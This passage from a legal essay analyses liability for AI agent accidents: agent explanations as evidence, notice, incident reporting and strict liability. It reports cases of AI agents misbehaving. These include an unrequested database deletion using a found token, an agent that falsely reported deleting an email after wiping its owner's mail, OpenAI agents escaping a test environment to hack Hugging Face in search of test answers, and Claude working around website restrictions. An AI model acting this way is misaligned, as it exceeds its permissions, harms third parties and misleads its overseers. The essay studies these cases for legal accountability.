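An agent's explanation could strengthen hindsight bias by drawing the jury's attention to the facts that turned out to matter. In its reply, the PocketOS agent pointed out that it had not read the documentation and that nobody had requested the deletion. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." Someone following the session before the deletion would have seen those two facts among many others that turned out not to matter.

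The form of the reply may also mislead jurors into treating it as a guilty plea. People usually believe a confession because the speaker has something to lose by making it, but an agent has nothing to lose. The agent also wrote the reply with information about the outcome, so hindsight would already have shaped the account before jurors added their own. Neither Fischhoff nor Kamin and Rachlinski tested confessions by people or machines, so it is unclear how much difference this would make.

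The effect might sometimes help the deployer. In the debrief after the Cincinnati installation, the agent gave conflicting accounts and blamed its own "critical judgment". Under the laboratory's written guidelines, it was supposed to ask first about anything uncertain, but also to "be resourceful before asking". Cuadros and Maiga explain that nothing established which instruction took priority, and that no policy covered installing software. A juror who heard only the debrief might blame the agent and overlook the people who wrote the guidelines.

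A judge's warning about hindsight bias may not reduce it much. Kamin and Rachlinski gave one of their trial groups an instruction that described the bias and asked jurors to consider how else things could have turned out. The instruction made no significant difference, although with about 25 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit. They also discuss a proposal to split the trial, so that the jury decides on carelessness before it learns what happened. Jurors would still guess that there had been an accident, since otherwise there would be no trial.

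A party could instead adapt the study's planning hearing. An expert would show independent engineers the deployer's agent set-up as it stood the day before the accident, along with several set-ups where nothing went wrong, without saying which one preceded the accident. The engineers would then say which precautions they would add to each. If most of them asked for a token with narrower permissions in the PocketOS case, that would be better evidence of what a reasonable deployer would have done than anything the agent wrote afterwards.

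### Whose statement the explanation is

The hearsay rule in the US Federal Rules of Evidence generally bars a witness from repeating what someone said outside court to prove that it was true. Rule 801(d)(2) exempts statements by the opposing party, including those made by that party's "agent or employee" about matters within the scope of the job. If a delivery driver tells a police officer that he was looking at his phone when he hit a cyclist, the cyclist can use the remark against the driver's employer.

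The hearsay exemption covers the human representatives of agency law, so it does not extend to the PocketOS reply. The claimant does not need the exemption, because Rule 801 defines a statement as something a *person* asserts, which leaves an AI's output outside the hearsay rule. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog as *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no evidence rule squarely stops a victim or police officer from testifying that ChatGPT had identified the culprit.

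*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) reaches the same result for a different reason. According to the report, the hearsay rule probably does not apply because the remedy for hearsay is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, which would exclude some of them and admit others under the existing exceptions. A court would then have to decide whether a deployer's software counts as its "agent" under Rule 801(d)(2). If it does, the software's explanation is as easy to admit as the driver's remark.

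That question may not matter for PocketOS, because the exemption also covers a statement that a party has shown it believes to be true, whoever made it. Crane published the agent's reply under a title that called it a written confession, so the rental firms could argue that he had adopted it as true. He could answer that he was reporting what the agent wrote without vouching for every line.

It also matters what the claimant is trying to prove. If the rental firms want to prove that the agent guessed, they are relying on the truth of what it wrote. They could instead use the text to prove only that the model can apply a rule about git to a storage volume. The text itself is evidence of that, whether or not the agent's account of its motives is true. This second use is safer, and the claimant's argument depends on it.

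Even if the agent's explanation is relevant, a judge can still exclude it under Rule 403 if the danger of unfair prejudice or of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as evidence. A deployer could argue that one reply written after the loss adds little to the logs and sounds far more damning than it is. That argument is stronger if an expert has rerun the agent, because the jury can then hear those results, which are better evidence, instead.

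### Repairs and inquiries after the accident

If a company makes a staircase safer after someone falls, the victim cannot use the repair to prove that the old staircase was unsafe. Rule 407 excludes evidence of later measures that would have made the earlier harm less likely, when a claimant offers it to prove negligence or a defect, mainly because people might otherwise put off repairs. A claimant may still use the repair for other purposes, such as showing that a safer staircase was feasible if the company disputes it.

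After the Cincinnati incident, the laboratory updated the agent's instructions with a "zero tolerance" policy on system changes, and the agent was debriefed. If someone had sued over the incident, Rule 407 would have barred them from using the new policy to prove that the laboratory should have had one earlier. The rule would not have applied to the debrief, because questioning an agent after an installation would not have made that installation less likely.

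Federal appeals courts have generally distinguished remedial measures from the investigations that precede them. In *Prentiss & Carlisle v. Koehring-Waterous* (1992), the First Circuit held that the rule against using later remedial measures to prove fault does not cover a manufacturer's analysis of an accident, even though such an analysis often leads to repairs. The Ninth Circuit read the rule more broadly in *Maddox v. City of Los Angeles* (1986), treating a police disciplinary investigation as a remedial measure. Under the majority approach, a deployer that questions its agent and then adds a pre-action check can keep the check out of evidence as proof of fault, but probably not the agent's answers that persuaded it to add the check.

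The difference is awkward, because a company usually has to find out what went wrong before it can fix it. But a court that excluded every inquiry would lose some of the best evidence of how accidents happen. If a deployer's lawyers question the agent to prepare for a lawsuit, the work-product rule may also let the deployer withhold the questions and answers from the other side. The rule would not protect logs that already existed, and it is of little use once a founder has posted the whole exchange publicly.

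### The stalled rule on AI evidence

When a human expert gives an opinion in a federal court, Rule 702 requires the side offering it to show that the opinion will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts and comes from reliable methods reliably applied. A witness who simply reads out an AI's answer may escape these requirements. The advisory committee tried to close this gap with a new Rule 707, which would apply the same tests to AI output that would count as expert opinion if a person gave it.

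The committee published a first version in August 2025 but decided on 7 May 2026 not to proceed with it for now. Furman sets out a revised draft, under which the side offering the evidence would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system produced it. The committee would have to seek public comment again before adopting that draft. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (May 2026), no version could take effect for more than three years.

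According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the committee then scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

Some critics feared that the rule would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without an expert. The law professor Andrea Roth, quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, replied that "the status quo already allows this." Lawyers seem to have rarely done so. One witness, whose testimony U.S. Courts (2026) published, searched for cases in which a party had offered a generative AI's conclusions without an expert and had found none by January 2026.

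The revised rule would probably cover the PocketOS agent's account of why the deletion was dangerous, because an engineer would have to testify as an expert to give the same account. It probably would not cover a log entry recording that a command ran. Under the committee's draft note, a judge would consider whether anyone had validated the system in similar circumstances, what records it keeps and deletes, and whether someone else could reproduce the output. A single reply to an upset customer would be weak on all three points. A judge can already consider these points when weighing the explanation under Rule 403.

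### The incentive not to ask

If an agent's explanation can increase a deployer's liability, a cautious deployer may stop asking for one. It may also keep shorter logs or switch off the written reasoning that some agents produce before they act. A developer could train its models to give blander answers about their own mistakes, which would undo work by OpenAI and others on getting models to confess honestly. These changes would make accidents harder to understand and therefore to prevent.

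This is a serious objection to any rule under which the explanation itself raises the standard of care. It is much weaker if liability depends on what the agent could have recognised beforehand and what the deployer should have known about it. Under that rule, a deployer gains little by not asking, because the victim's expert can ask a fresh copy of the agent. The deployer also loses the chance to learn that its agent would not have noticed the danger, which would be a good answer to the claim that a self-review would have prevented the harm. And if a second accident follows, the decision not to investigate the first will look bad.

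The expert's test does depend on the logs, however, so a party could benefit from destroying them, though the law already discourages this. A party that reasonably expects a lawsuit must preserve the relevant records. For PocketOS, that duty would have begun by the time Crane contacted lawyers. If a party then loses electronic records because it failed to take reasonable steps, and nobody can restore or replace them, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets the court order measures to repair the damage to the other side's case. If the party meant to deprive its opponent of the records, the judge can tell the jury to presume that they were unfavourable to the party that lost them, which is called an adverse inference.

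These rules leave two gaps. A federal court cannot order an adverse inference for carelessness alone, so a deployer that loses its logs through neglect faces milder consequences. The duty to preserve also applies only to records that exist, so it does not cover a company that never switched on logging.

Yao would fill both gaps by requiring whoever controls the logging to record prompts, tool calls, approvals and permissions in a form that nobody can secretly alter. If the records were missing or selective, a court could infer that the missing evidence was unfavourable to the party that controlled the logging, or make that party disprove the claim. Yao's reason is that the company most likely to be liable also holds the main evidence.

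This is a good answer to the objection because it penalizes companies for not keeping records. It goes beyond present law, though, and courts would have to apply it carefully. A small business that uses Cursor may have no say in what Cursor records, so the penalty should fall on the company that decided what to record. Full logs also contain customers' data, and a deployer that deletes them after a reasonable period for privacy reasons should not be treated like one that deletes them just after an accident.

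### How to take an explanation that is worth having

The investigator should copy the session before asking anything, because the question and any accusation before it become part of the agent's record. The copy should include the instructions, everything the agent's tools returned, the model version and its settings. The Cincinnati agent's operators left its settings at the provider's defaults. If the provider later changed those defaults, an expert could rerun the agent with the same model version and still get a different range of answers.

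The investigator's first question to the agent should not assume that anyone was at fault. "Describe what happened in this session and whether you would do anything differently" is better than "Why did you ignore your instructions?" Cuadros and Maiga recommend more structured questions. The investigator can ask those in separate copies of the session, so that they do not influence the answers to the open question.

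The investigator also needs to know how much of the explanation depends on the outcome. Suppose the investigator puts the open question to 40 copies of the session. Twenty include the news that live data was lost, and the other 20 stop just before the command took effect. If 18 of the first group say that the agent should have checked the volume, but only 3 of the second group do, most of the insight came from knowing the outcome. If the figures are 18 and 16, the danger was apparent from the information the agent already had. This is Fischhoff's design with copies of an agent in place of students. The investigator must keep all 40 answers, because a party that could choose among them could easily find a damning one or a harmless one.

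Finally, someone has to compare the agent's answers with the records. Cuadros and Maiga list each of their main claims beside its source, such as the command history for what the agent ran and a comparison of two files for the overwritten registry. This method also shows how far to trust the debrief. For example, the agent said that it had seen each technical problem as a mere obstacle. The logs show that it kept going after each failure, but not how it saw the problems.

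Crane's exchange with his agent met few of these conditions, and nobody could expect a founder to run 40 trials while his customers were turning drivers away. The agent's reply is still a useful lead because it suggests which questions an expert should put to a fresh copy, beginning with whether anyone had asked for a deletion.

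## How test results and incident reports change the duties of developers and deployers

An agent's explanation of an accident may help to prevent the next one. Once Crane had read his agent's reply, PocketOS knew things about the agent that it might not have known the day before. If the agent had deleted another volume in May, a court would have judged the company in light of that knowledge. Such knowledge is relevant to the claimant's third premise, that the deployer knew, or should have known, that the agent could recognise the hazard before acting.

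### What a company can have notice of

*Notice* is information that makes a party aware of a risk, or would make a reasonable party aware of it. A deployer can have notice of three separate facts about an agent:

- It can recognise a hazard when something makes it consider the question.
- It may go ahead regardless.
- A workable safeguard exists.

The third premise covers only recognition, which alone gives a company little reason to act. A drug wholesaler that knows only that its agent can tell a full cold room from an empty one has reason to relax. It has reason to take precautions once it learns that the agent may go ahead regardless of whether the room is full. That knowledge is enough to require narrow permissions, whatever the agent can recognise.

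A claimant who complains that an agent did not review its own command must show that the deployer had reason to think that the agent might propose a harmful command, that a review would catch it, and that such a review was available. The argument's third premise is therefore too narrow.

Each fact also needs its own evidence. Accident logs show that the agent may go ahead despite a hazard. If the agent correctly explains its mistake afterwards, that shows it had the relevant rule. Repeated trials are needed to test whether it would have recognised the hazard beforehand. A company learns from its suppliers, their documentation or the trade press that a safeguard exists.

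Documentation can also mislead customers. Crane complains that Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands. A customer who read the advertisement knew that such safeguards existed, but also had some reason to believe that one was already running. Such an assurance weakens the case against the deployer and strengthens the case against the supplier.

### A first accident, a second, and another company's

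Suppose Alder, the wholesaler with the more articulate agent, has its accident in March. Nobody at Alder has seen the agent break a rule, and nobody has published a similar case. To establish notice, the claimant must show that a reasonable wholesaler would have tested the agent before giving it control of a cold room. That argument is plausible because the room holds insulin, but it would be weak against a company whose agent sorted marketing photographs.

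In June, the same agent deals with another nuisance alarm by switching off the ventilation in a packing hall, and several workers collapse. Alder now has its own logs from March and the agent's statement that it had needed a pharmacist's approval. Alder learned in March that the agent silences alarms by switching off equipment without authority, and the agent did so again in June, though Alder's lawyers may say that the first accident concerned refrigeration and that nobody expected trouble with ventilation. If the agent had instead emailed a confidential price list to a competitor in June, the March accident would have been much weaker notice.

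Alder must also have had time to respond. It could have removed the agent's access to the off switches in an afternoon and taken longer to decide on a permanent fix, so a gap of three months is ample.

Birch, the other wholesaler, has had no accident but could have read about Alder's. How much notice this gives Birch depends on whether the news reached companies like it, whether it uses the same agent with similar access, and how long it has had to react. National news organisations, technology sites and an accountancy body all covered the PocketOS deletion. A company that left a powerful token within a coding agent's reach that summer would struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

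A public report can also give notice to one party but not another. If the Railway customer who lost a volume on 13 April complained promptly on the support forum, the complaint gave Railway notice that customers were losing data through immediate deletion. It hardly gave PocketOS notice, because a reasonable customer doesn't read every thread on a supplier's forum.

Early reports of an accident are often wrong, and the reports of permanent data loss at PocketOS probably were. This matters less than it seems, because Crane's first post already described an agent using a token it had found in an unrelated file, which Railway never disputed.

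### Animals with known dangerous tendencies

The common law has long treated a dog's keeper differently once the keeper knows that the dog is dangerous. Under section 23 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, keepers are liable without proof of carelessness if they knew or had reason to know that an animal had dangerous tendencies abnormal for its category, and those tendencies caused the harm. The rule's popular name, "one free bite," is misleading, because a lunge at a postman can be enough to give the keeper notice, and an owner who lets an unfamiliar dog loose among toddlers may be negligent the first time it bites.

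For AI agents, the useful part of the rule is that the harm must be linked to the known tendency. An owner who knows that a dog bites is not strictly liable when the dog runs under a bicycle. Similarly, Alder's experience in March is relevant to the ventilation but barely relevant to the price list.

However, notice about an agent applies more widely than notice about a dog, and it goes out of date faster. A bite in Leeds reveals nothing about a dog in Bristol, but a deletion by an agent at one company is evidence about every copy of the same model with similar tools and access. It would be absurd to excuse each copy's first deletion. A dog's temperament also stays much the same from one day to the next, while a developer can replace a model overnight and a deployer can change its behaviour with new instructions.

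The requirement that the tendency be "abnormal" is harder to meet. If most agents sometimes break rules they can state, the tendency is normal for their category, and section 23 would not apply. A claimant would then have to rely on ordinary negligence or compare agents to wild animals, whose keepers are strictly liable even without notice of a dangerous tendency.

A dog's keeper is usually the one who notices early warnings such as growling, but most of the early warnings about an AI agent reach its developer rather than its deployer.

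### Who holds the evidence

A developer can have far more evidence of an agent's rare failures than any one deployer. Suppose, for illustration, that a coding agent makes one unrequested destructive deletion in every 200,000 tasks. A small company that gives it 5,000 tasks a year would have about a 2.5% chance of seeing one that year. A developer with 10,000 such customers would have about 250 a year to study, provided that customers report them or the product records them. The company could therefore reasonably believe that its agent never makes such deletions, even when the developer has evidence that it does.

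Developers can also run evaluations that give an agent the opportunity to do harm without putting real data at risk. Anthropic, for example, has tested its automatic check on real cases of overreach. Few deployers have the cases, the staff or the computing budget to do the same.

But the developer in the example does not know which of its 10,000 customers keep live data on a volume labelled "test", have given the agent an administrator's token, or store insulin. A deployer knows the task, the permissions and the stakes, or can find them out. In terms of the Hand formula, the developer has better evidence about the probability of a mistake, and the deployer about the size of the loss.

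### What each side should do with it

The developer and the deployer should therefore each take the precautions that their information and means allow, and give each other the information they need.

A developer's duty begins with testing whether the agent recognises common hazards and whether it then stops, since one result does not predict the other. The tests should give the agent the same kinds of access that customers do. If a developer sells an agent with a command line that can delete databases, it should test how the agent uses that command line as well as how well it writes code.

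Developers' warnings are useful only if they are specific. A deployer can't learn what to change from "AI can make mistakes." If the warning is "This agent may use any credential it can read, even when its instructions forbid destructive commands," the deployer knows to move the credentials. Developers can fairly object that they cannot anticipate every use and that customers will ignore a list of 200 warnings, but these are reasons to focus on the few failures that recur in testing and in incident reports.

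Test results and incident reports are also reasons to make the product safe by default. Many customers never change a setting, and a warning works only if somebody reads it in time. If a developer can switch on a good check for everyone at little cost, recommending that customers turn it on themselves is a poor substitute. The same applies to Railway, whose decision to make deletions recoverable protected customers who knew nothing about the risk.

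Developers keep learning about an agent after they sell it, and American law can require them to warn existing customers. In *Comstock v. General Motors* (1959), General Motors discovered soon after selling its 1953 Buicks that the power brakes could fail. It told dealers to repair cars that came in but did not tell the owners. One owner's brakes failed, and he took the car to a dealer, where a mechanic forgot about the problem, drove the car and crushed a colleague's leg. The Supreme Court of Michigan held that General Motors should have warned the owners promptly, and that the mechanic's forgetfulness did not necessarily excuse the company.

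Under section 10 of the *Restatement*'s volume on product liability, a reasonable seller would warn customers after a sale if it knows or should know of a substantial risk, can identify the people to warn, can reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk, and can reach them in a way that lets them act. The risk must also be great enough to justify the burden of warning. Courts may disagree about whether a hosted AI agent counts as a product, but the conditions suit it well. Its developer can reach users more easily than General Motors, which had to trace cars, because it usually has an email address for every account and can display a message inside the program.

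A developer that changes the model should also announce the change, because a deployer's own test results may no longer hold. For example, a deployer that spent a week confirming that its agent asks before deleting anything can't be certain that next month's version will do the same.

The deployer's main duty is configuration. The deployer decides which credentials the agent can read, whether a person must approve certain actions, and where the backups are. It also has to state rules that only it knows, such as which colleagues' files the agent must leave alone. After that, it should monitor the agent closely enough to notice near misses, because a blocked deletion is as informative about the agent as a completed one.

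Finally, the deployer has to respond to warnings. A company that receives a specific warning about credentials and leaves them in place for months is like the farmer who was warned about his haystack. The warning does not necessarily free the developer from liability, particularly if a safer default would have cost little. If no warning came, the deployer has a better excuse. When Crane says he had no idea how powerful his token was, he is partly complaining that Railway failed to tell him.

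### The mail server in *Agents of Chaos*

A case from *Agents of Chaos* (2026), by Natalie Shapira and colleagues, is a harder test of this division. The researchers gave agents email accounts, lasting memory and the ability to run commands, and spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to such tools.

One researcher, who was not the agent's owner, asked the agent to keep a secret and then to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting a single message, so it eventually wiped its owner's local mail set-up and reported that the secret was gone. But the original message was still in the account at the email provider.

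The paper lists several parties possibly at fault: the stranger, the agent, the owner, the framework's developers and the company that trained the model. Nobody in the experiment was careless, because the researchers wanted to see what would go wrong. Suppose instead that a small accountancy firm had used the same setup, and a stranger's message had led the agent to wipe the mail of a client's account manager.

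The firm had let strangers message an agent that could run any command, and only the firm knew whose mail was at risk. If OpenClaw's documentation made the danger clear, the firm probably breached its duty. The framework's developers decided what the agent could do by default. They could have made it refuse destructive requests from anyone but the owner, and given it a way to delete a single email. The model's trainer could have discovered that the model tends to take drastic steps when it lacks the right tool, and warned framework developers.

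"Developer" therefore covers two organisations with different evidence, and a warning has to pass from one to the other before it reaches the deployer. The division is also harder to apply when volunteers write the framework as free software. They may have no customer list, incident data or money, so a court would expect less of them, and the firm that chose their product for its clients' mail would have to do more of the testing itself.

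A firm that monitored the agent only through the agent's reports would have believed that one message had been sent, because the agent falsely reported success. The firm would have had to check the mail system to find out what had happened.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was both developer and deployer when its agents attacked Hugging Face. It was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet, but they got out. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, apparently while looking for answers to the test.

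Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI announced its role five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the company strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, though a lack of malice would not be a defence to negligence.

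OpenAI's own documents are the best evidence of what notice it had. In its technical report on the attack, OpenAI says that agents used an internal system in May to communicate with one another in unexpected ways. In early July, agents compromised that system and caused an outage. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. Constantin (2026) goes further in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, describing the events of May as models escaping their environment while OpenAI let the evaluation continue.

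The two descriptions of what happened in May imply different degrees of notice. Unexpected messages between agents are a reason to investigate, while agents outside the environment built to contain them are a reason to stop the test. By July, though, OpenAI had clear warning, because it had seen its own agents cause an outage.

OpenAI also concludes that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. It had disabled certain safeguards so that the evaluations would measure the models' true capabilities. That is a legitimate reason to remove a safeguard that makes a model refuse, but a weaker reason to go without one that only alerts a person, because an alert doesn't change the test result. OpenAI reached its conclusion about the guardrails in hindsight, so they might have performed less well or raised more false alarms in ordinary use. Still, the company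 knew such safeguards existed, because it had built them.

Little of this depends on whether the agents recognised they were doing something wrong. Evidence that they might go ahead regardless, together with an available safeguard, was enough to call for more care.

How OpenAI classified the incident affects what it should do next. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page that tracks such cases, OpenAI explains that it first saw the attack mainly as a security problem and later concluded that the models had turned to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Repairing the test environment is enough if the problem is a flaw there, but if the problem is a tendency in the models, the company has notice of a risk wherever those models face a hard task.

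Outsiders have less information. OpenAI commissioned an analysis from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research but asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period shows how the agents carried out the attack, but it leaves out May, which matters more to whether OpenAI had been warned.

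### California's suit of 16 November

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on the law of public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that a community shares. The state wants the court to end the alleged practices, order the return of money and the surrender of profits, and impose civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

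Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models behaved unpredictably and could take destructive and deceptive actions to complete a task, but removed their safeguards and tested them in "a flawed and exploitable testing environment without proper oversight". It also alleges that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. No court has ruled on these allegations.

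A negligence lawyer would distinguish "ignored" from "missed". A company that ignores a sign has actual knowledge of the risk, but if it misses the sign, it has at most constructive knowledge, and the claimant must show that reasonable monitoring would have caught it. The state makes that argument too, alleging that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later.

The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Whether an incident proves that OpenAI had notice of the risk depends on when the company learned of it or should have. An incident that happened in June but was discovered in September would not prove notice in July unless OpenAI should have found it sooner, though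 every incident on the list now counts as notice for the future.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) also quotes him on the company's steps since July, which include publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards. Those steps are relevant to whether a court needs to order changes, but they don't answer the allegation that OpenAI had enough warning in July. The reference to other labs resembles the tug owners' defence in *The T.J. Hooper*, that hardly anyone else carried a radio. It may even help the state, because a company should expect a problem that its whole industry has identified.

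The case may never produce a ruling on the standard of care, because the state has not pleaded negligence. By contrast, Florida's June 2026 suit over ChatGPT includes counts of negligence and strict liability (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026).

An earlier private suit depends more directly on what OpenAI knew. On 29 September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology accused OpenAI of violating a California computer crime law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the suit alleges that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's systems, or caused others to access them, "knowingly and without permission". Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports the nonprofit's allegation that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running amok. The suit cites AB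 316 to prevent OpenAI from blaming the agents, but that rule doesn't establish what OpenAI's staff knew, so the nonprofit still has to prove knowledge. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

### Anthropic's report of October 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, gives some support to Pusateri's point about other labs. Anthropic found that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

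In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. Fortune reported that the police objected to the two months it took to detect and report the incident. The delay matters for notice because a company cannot learn from its agent's mistake before discovering it.

The report bears on accidents after 9 October, because from then on Anthropic had actual knowledge that its model sometimes works around restrictions on live websites, and other developers could read about it. The report cannot show what OpenAI should have known in July or Crane in April. A deployer that gives Claude access to the web has weaker notice than Anthropic, because its set-up may differ from Anthropic's tests and a small business may never have seen the report. If Anthropic thinks Claude could also work around restrictions when customers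 use it, the reasoning in *Comstock* suggests that Anthropic should tell them directly.

### Reporting laws, and whether compliance is a defence

Legislatures have begun to require developers to report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework. They must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours.

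These laws have the most effect on what the developer itself knows. A company with 15 days to report needs people to track incidents and judge how serious they are, and once it has reported an incident it can hardly deny knowing about it. Because the deadline runs from discovery, a company might be tempted not to look. The doctrine of constructive knowledge removes much of that temptation, because a court hearing a negligence claim can treat the company as knowing what it should have discovered.

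Deployers learn much less from the reports. California exempts the reports from its public records law and plans to publish only anonymised annual summaries, from which a small company will not learn that its coding agent misuses tokens. The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Most of it concerns death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm, so the PocketOS deletion would not qualify. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute whether the Hugging Face attack meets that description.

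The EU AI Act is meant to send information both ways between suppliers and deployers. Its rules for high-risk systems cover uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. Suppliers of these systems must monitor them after sale and normally report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Deployers must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and tell the supplier about serious incidents, which would give developers evidence that only deployers have. But most coding agents fall outside the high-risk category. The Act separately requires suppliers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but Constantin notes that Europe's rules may not cover the model that OpenAI mainly blames, which it used only internally.

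In the United States, complying with such a law is evidence of reasonable care, but a jury can still find the defendant negligent for not doing more (*Restatement (Third) of Torts*, section 16). This is particularly likely with a reporting law, because telling a state office about an accident does not by itself prevent the next one. A developer that reported a deletion in 14 days but left the agent unchanged for a year would have obeyed SB 53 but might still have been careless.

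Breaking the law can count more heavily against a developer. Under section 14, a defendant who violates a safety statute without excuse is negligent if the statute was designed to prevent the type of accident that the violation caused and to protect a class of people that includes the victim. The victim of a second accident would still have to prove causation by showing that a timely report of the first would have led somebody to prevent the second. If reports are confidential, only the regulator or the developer could have acted on them.

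English law gives compliance more weight in some circumstances. A deployer that follows its supplier's instructions and knows nothing more is like the average employer in *Baker*, who could rely on the official noise limit. A developer with hundreds of incident reports is much more like the two firms that knew the limit was not enough, and it would struggle to defend itself by showing that it had met the legal minimum.

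## Whether strict liability would make the question disappear

A developer might defend itself against a claim of carelessness by saying it met the legal minimum, and a deployer by saying nobody warned it. Neither defense helps under strict liability, because the victim does not have to allege carelessness. If strict liability covered everyone behind an AI agent, courts might never have to ask what the agent understood.

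Strict liability would make the question disappear for some claims. But most existing strict rules that could cover AI apply to developers and leave deployers subject to negligence. Some of these rules contain tests that closely resemble negligence. Even under strict liability, when two companies contribute to one accident, they will still argue about whose fault it was.

### Three forms of strict liability

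The oldest rule that might impose strict liability for AI is the one on *abnormally dangerous activities*. Under it, a company that blasts rock with dynamite pays for the windows it breaks even if it took every precaution. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, would extend the rule to the development of frontier AI (the most capable models). *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* describes the activity as training and deploying systems with unpredictable and uncontrollable properties. Either courts or state legislatures could make the change.

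American courts apply strict liability to an activity only if it is uncommon and remains dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care. Coding agents probably fail both conditions, because a great many businesses now use them, and narrow permissions and separate backups remove most of the danger from an agent like the one at PocketOS. Shavell (2018) rejects the requirement that the activity be uncommon in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, and it is hard to see why an activity should escape strict liability because many people do it. A coding agent would still fail the other condition. Training a frontier model is a better candidate for strict liability, because few companies do it and nobody knows how to rule out dangerous behaviour by being careful.

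*Product liability* makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defect in its product. David Vladeck, a law professor at Georgetown University, applied it to driverless cars in 2014. He thought existing rules could handle accidents caused by human error in design, manufacture or instructions. He proposed that courts infer a defect from the accident itself in the rare case that nobody could trace it to such an error, even if strong evidence suggested there was no defect. The manufacturer might then bear the whole loss, because without knowing the cause it could not show that a supplier was to blame. Vladeck therefore suggested spreading the cost among all the companies that designed and built the car, or making the car a legal person with its own insurance.

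The proposal suits AI agents because it may be impossible to trace a bad decision to a particular fault in a model's training. It is less useful for accidents like the PocketOS deletion, where the broad token, the missing confirmation step and the badly placed backups are all known.

*Operator liability* would fall on whoever runs the system. The European Parliament called for such a rule for high-risk AI in 2020, and extending employers' vicarious liability to software would have a similar effect. The result can be the same under English law where a defendant owes a duty it cannot delegate. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* gives the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's example of a hospital trust that uses another company's diagnostic tool. If a fault in the tool harms a patient, the trust could be liable even though it took all reasonable steps, and would then have to seek a contribution from the developer.

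If strict liability covers only the developer, a victim who sues the deployer still has to prove carelessness, so the deployer's standard of care matters as much as before.

### How strict liability affects the amount of activity

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) sets out the main economic argument. Both rules give people a reason to take worthwhile precautions, but they differ in how much of a risky activity they encourage. Careful drivers still hit some pedestrians. Under negligence they do not pay for those accidents, so they ignore the danger to pedestrians when deciding whether to make a trip. Under strict liability they pay, so they drive only when the trip is worth more to them than the compensation they can expect to owe.

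The same reasoning applies to the invented deployer whose agent takes 10,000 risky actions a year. Narrow permissions, separate backups and a good review reduce the expected annual loss from $400,000 to $8,000, or 80 cents an action. Let *h* be this remaining harm per action, *v* the action's value to the deployer and *c* the deployer's cost of taking it. If the harm falls on other people, the action is worthwhile overall only when *v* > *c* + *h*. Under negligence, a careful deployer does not pay *h*, so it goes ahead whenever *v* > *c*. If *c* is 25 cents, it will let the agent take an action worth 50 cents to the company, although the total cost, including harm to others, is $1.05.

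A better check would reduce *h* but would not make the deployer take what remains into account. Strict liability would, and courts cannot reproduce that advantage by requiring more care.

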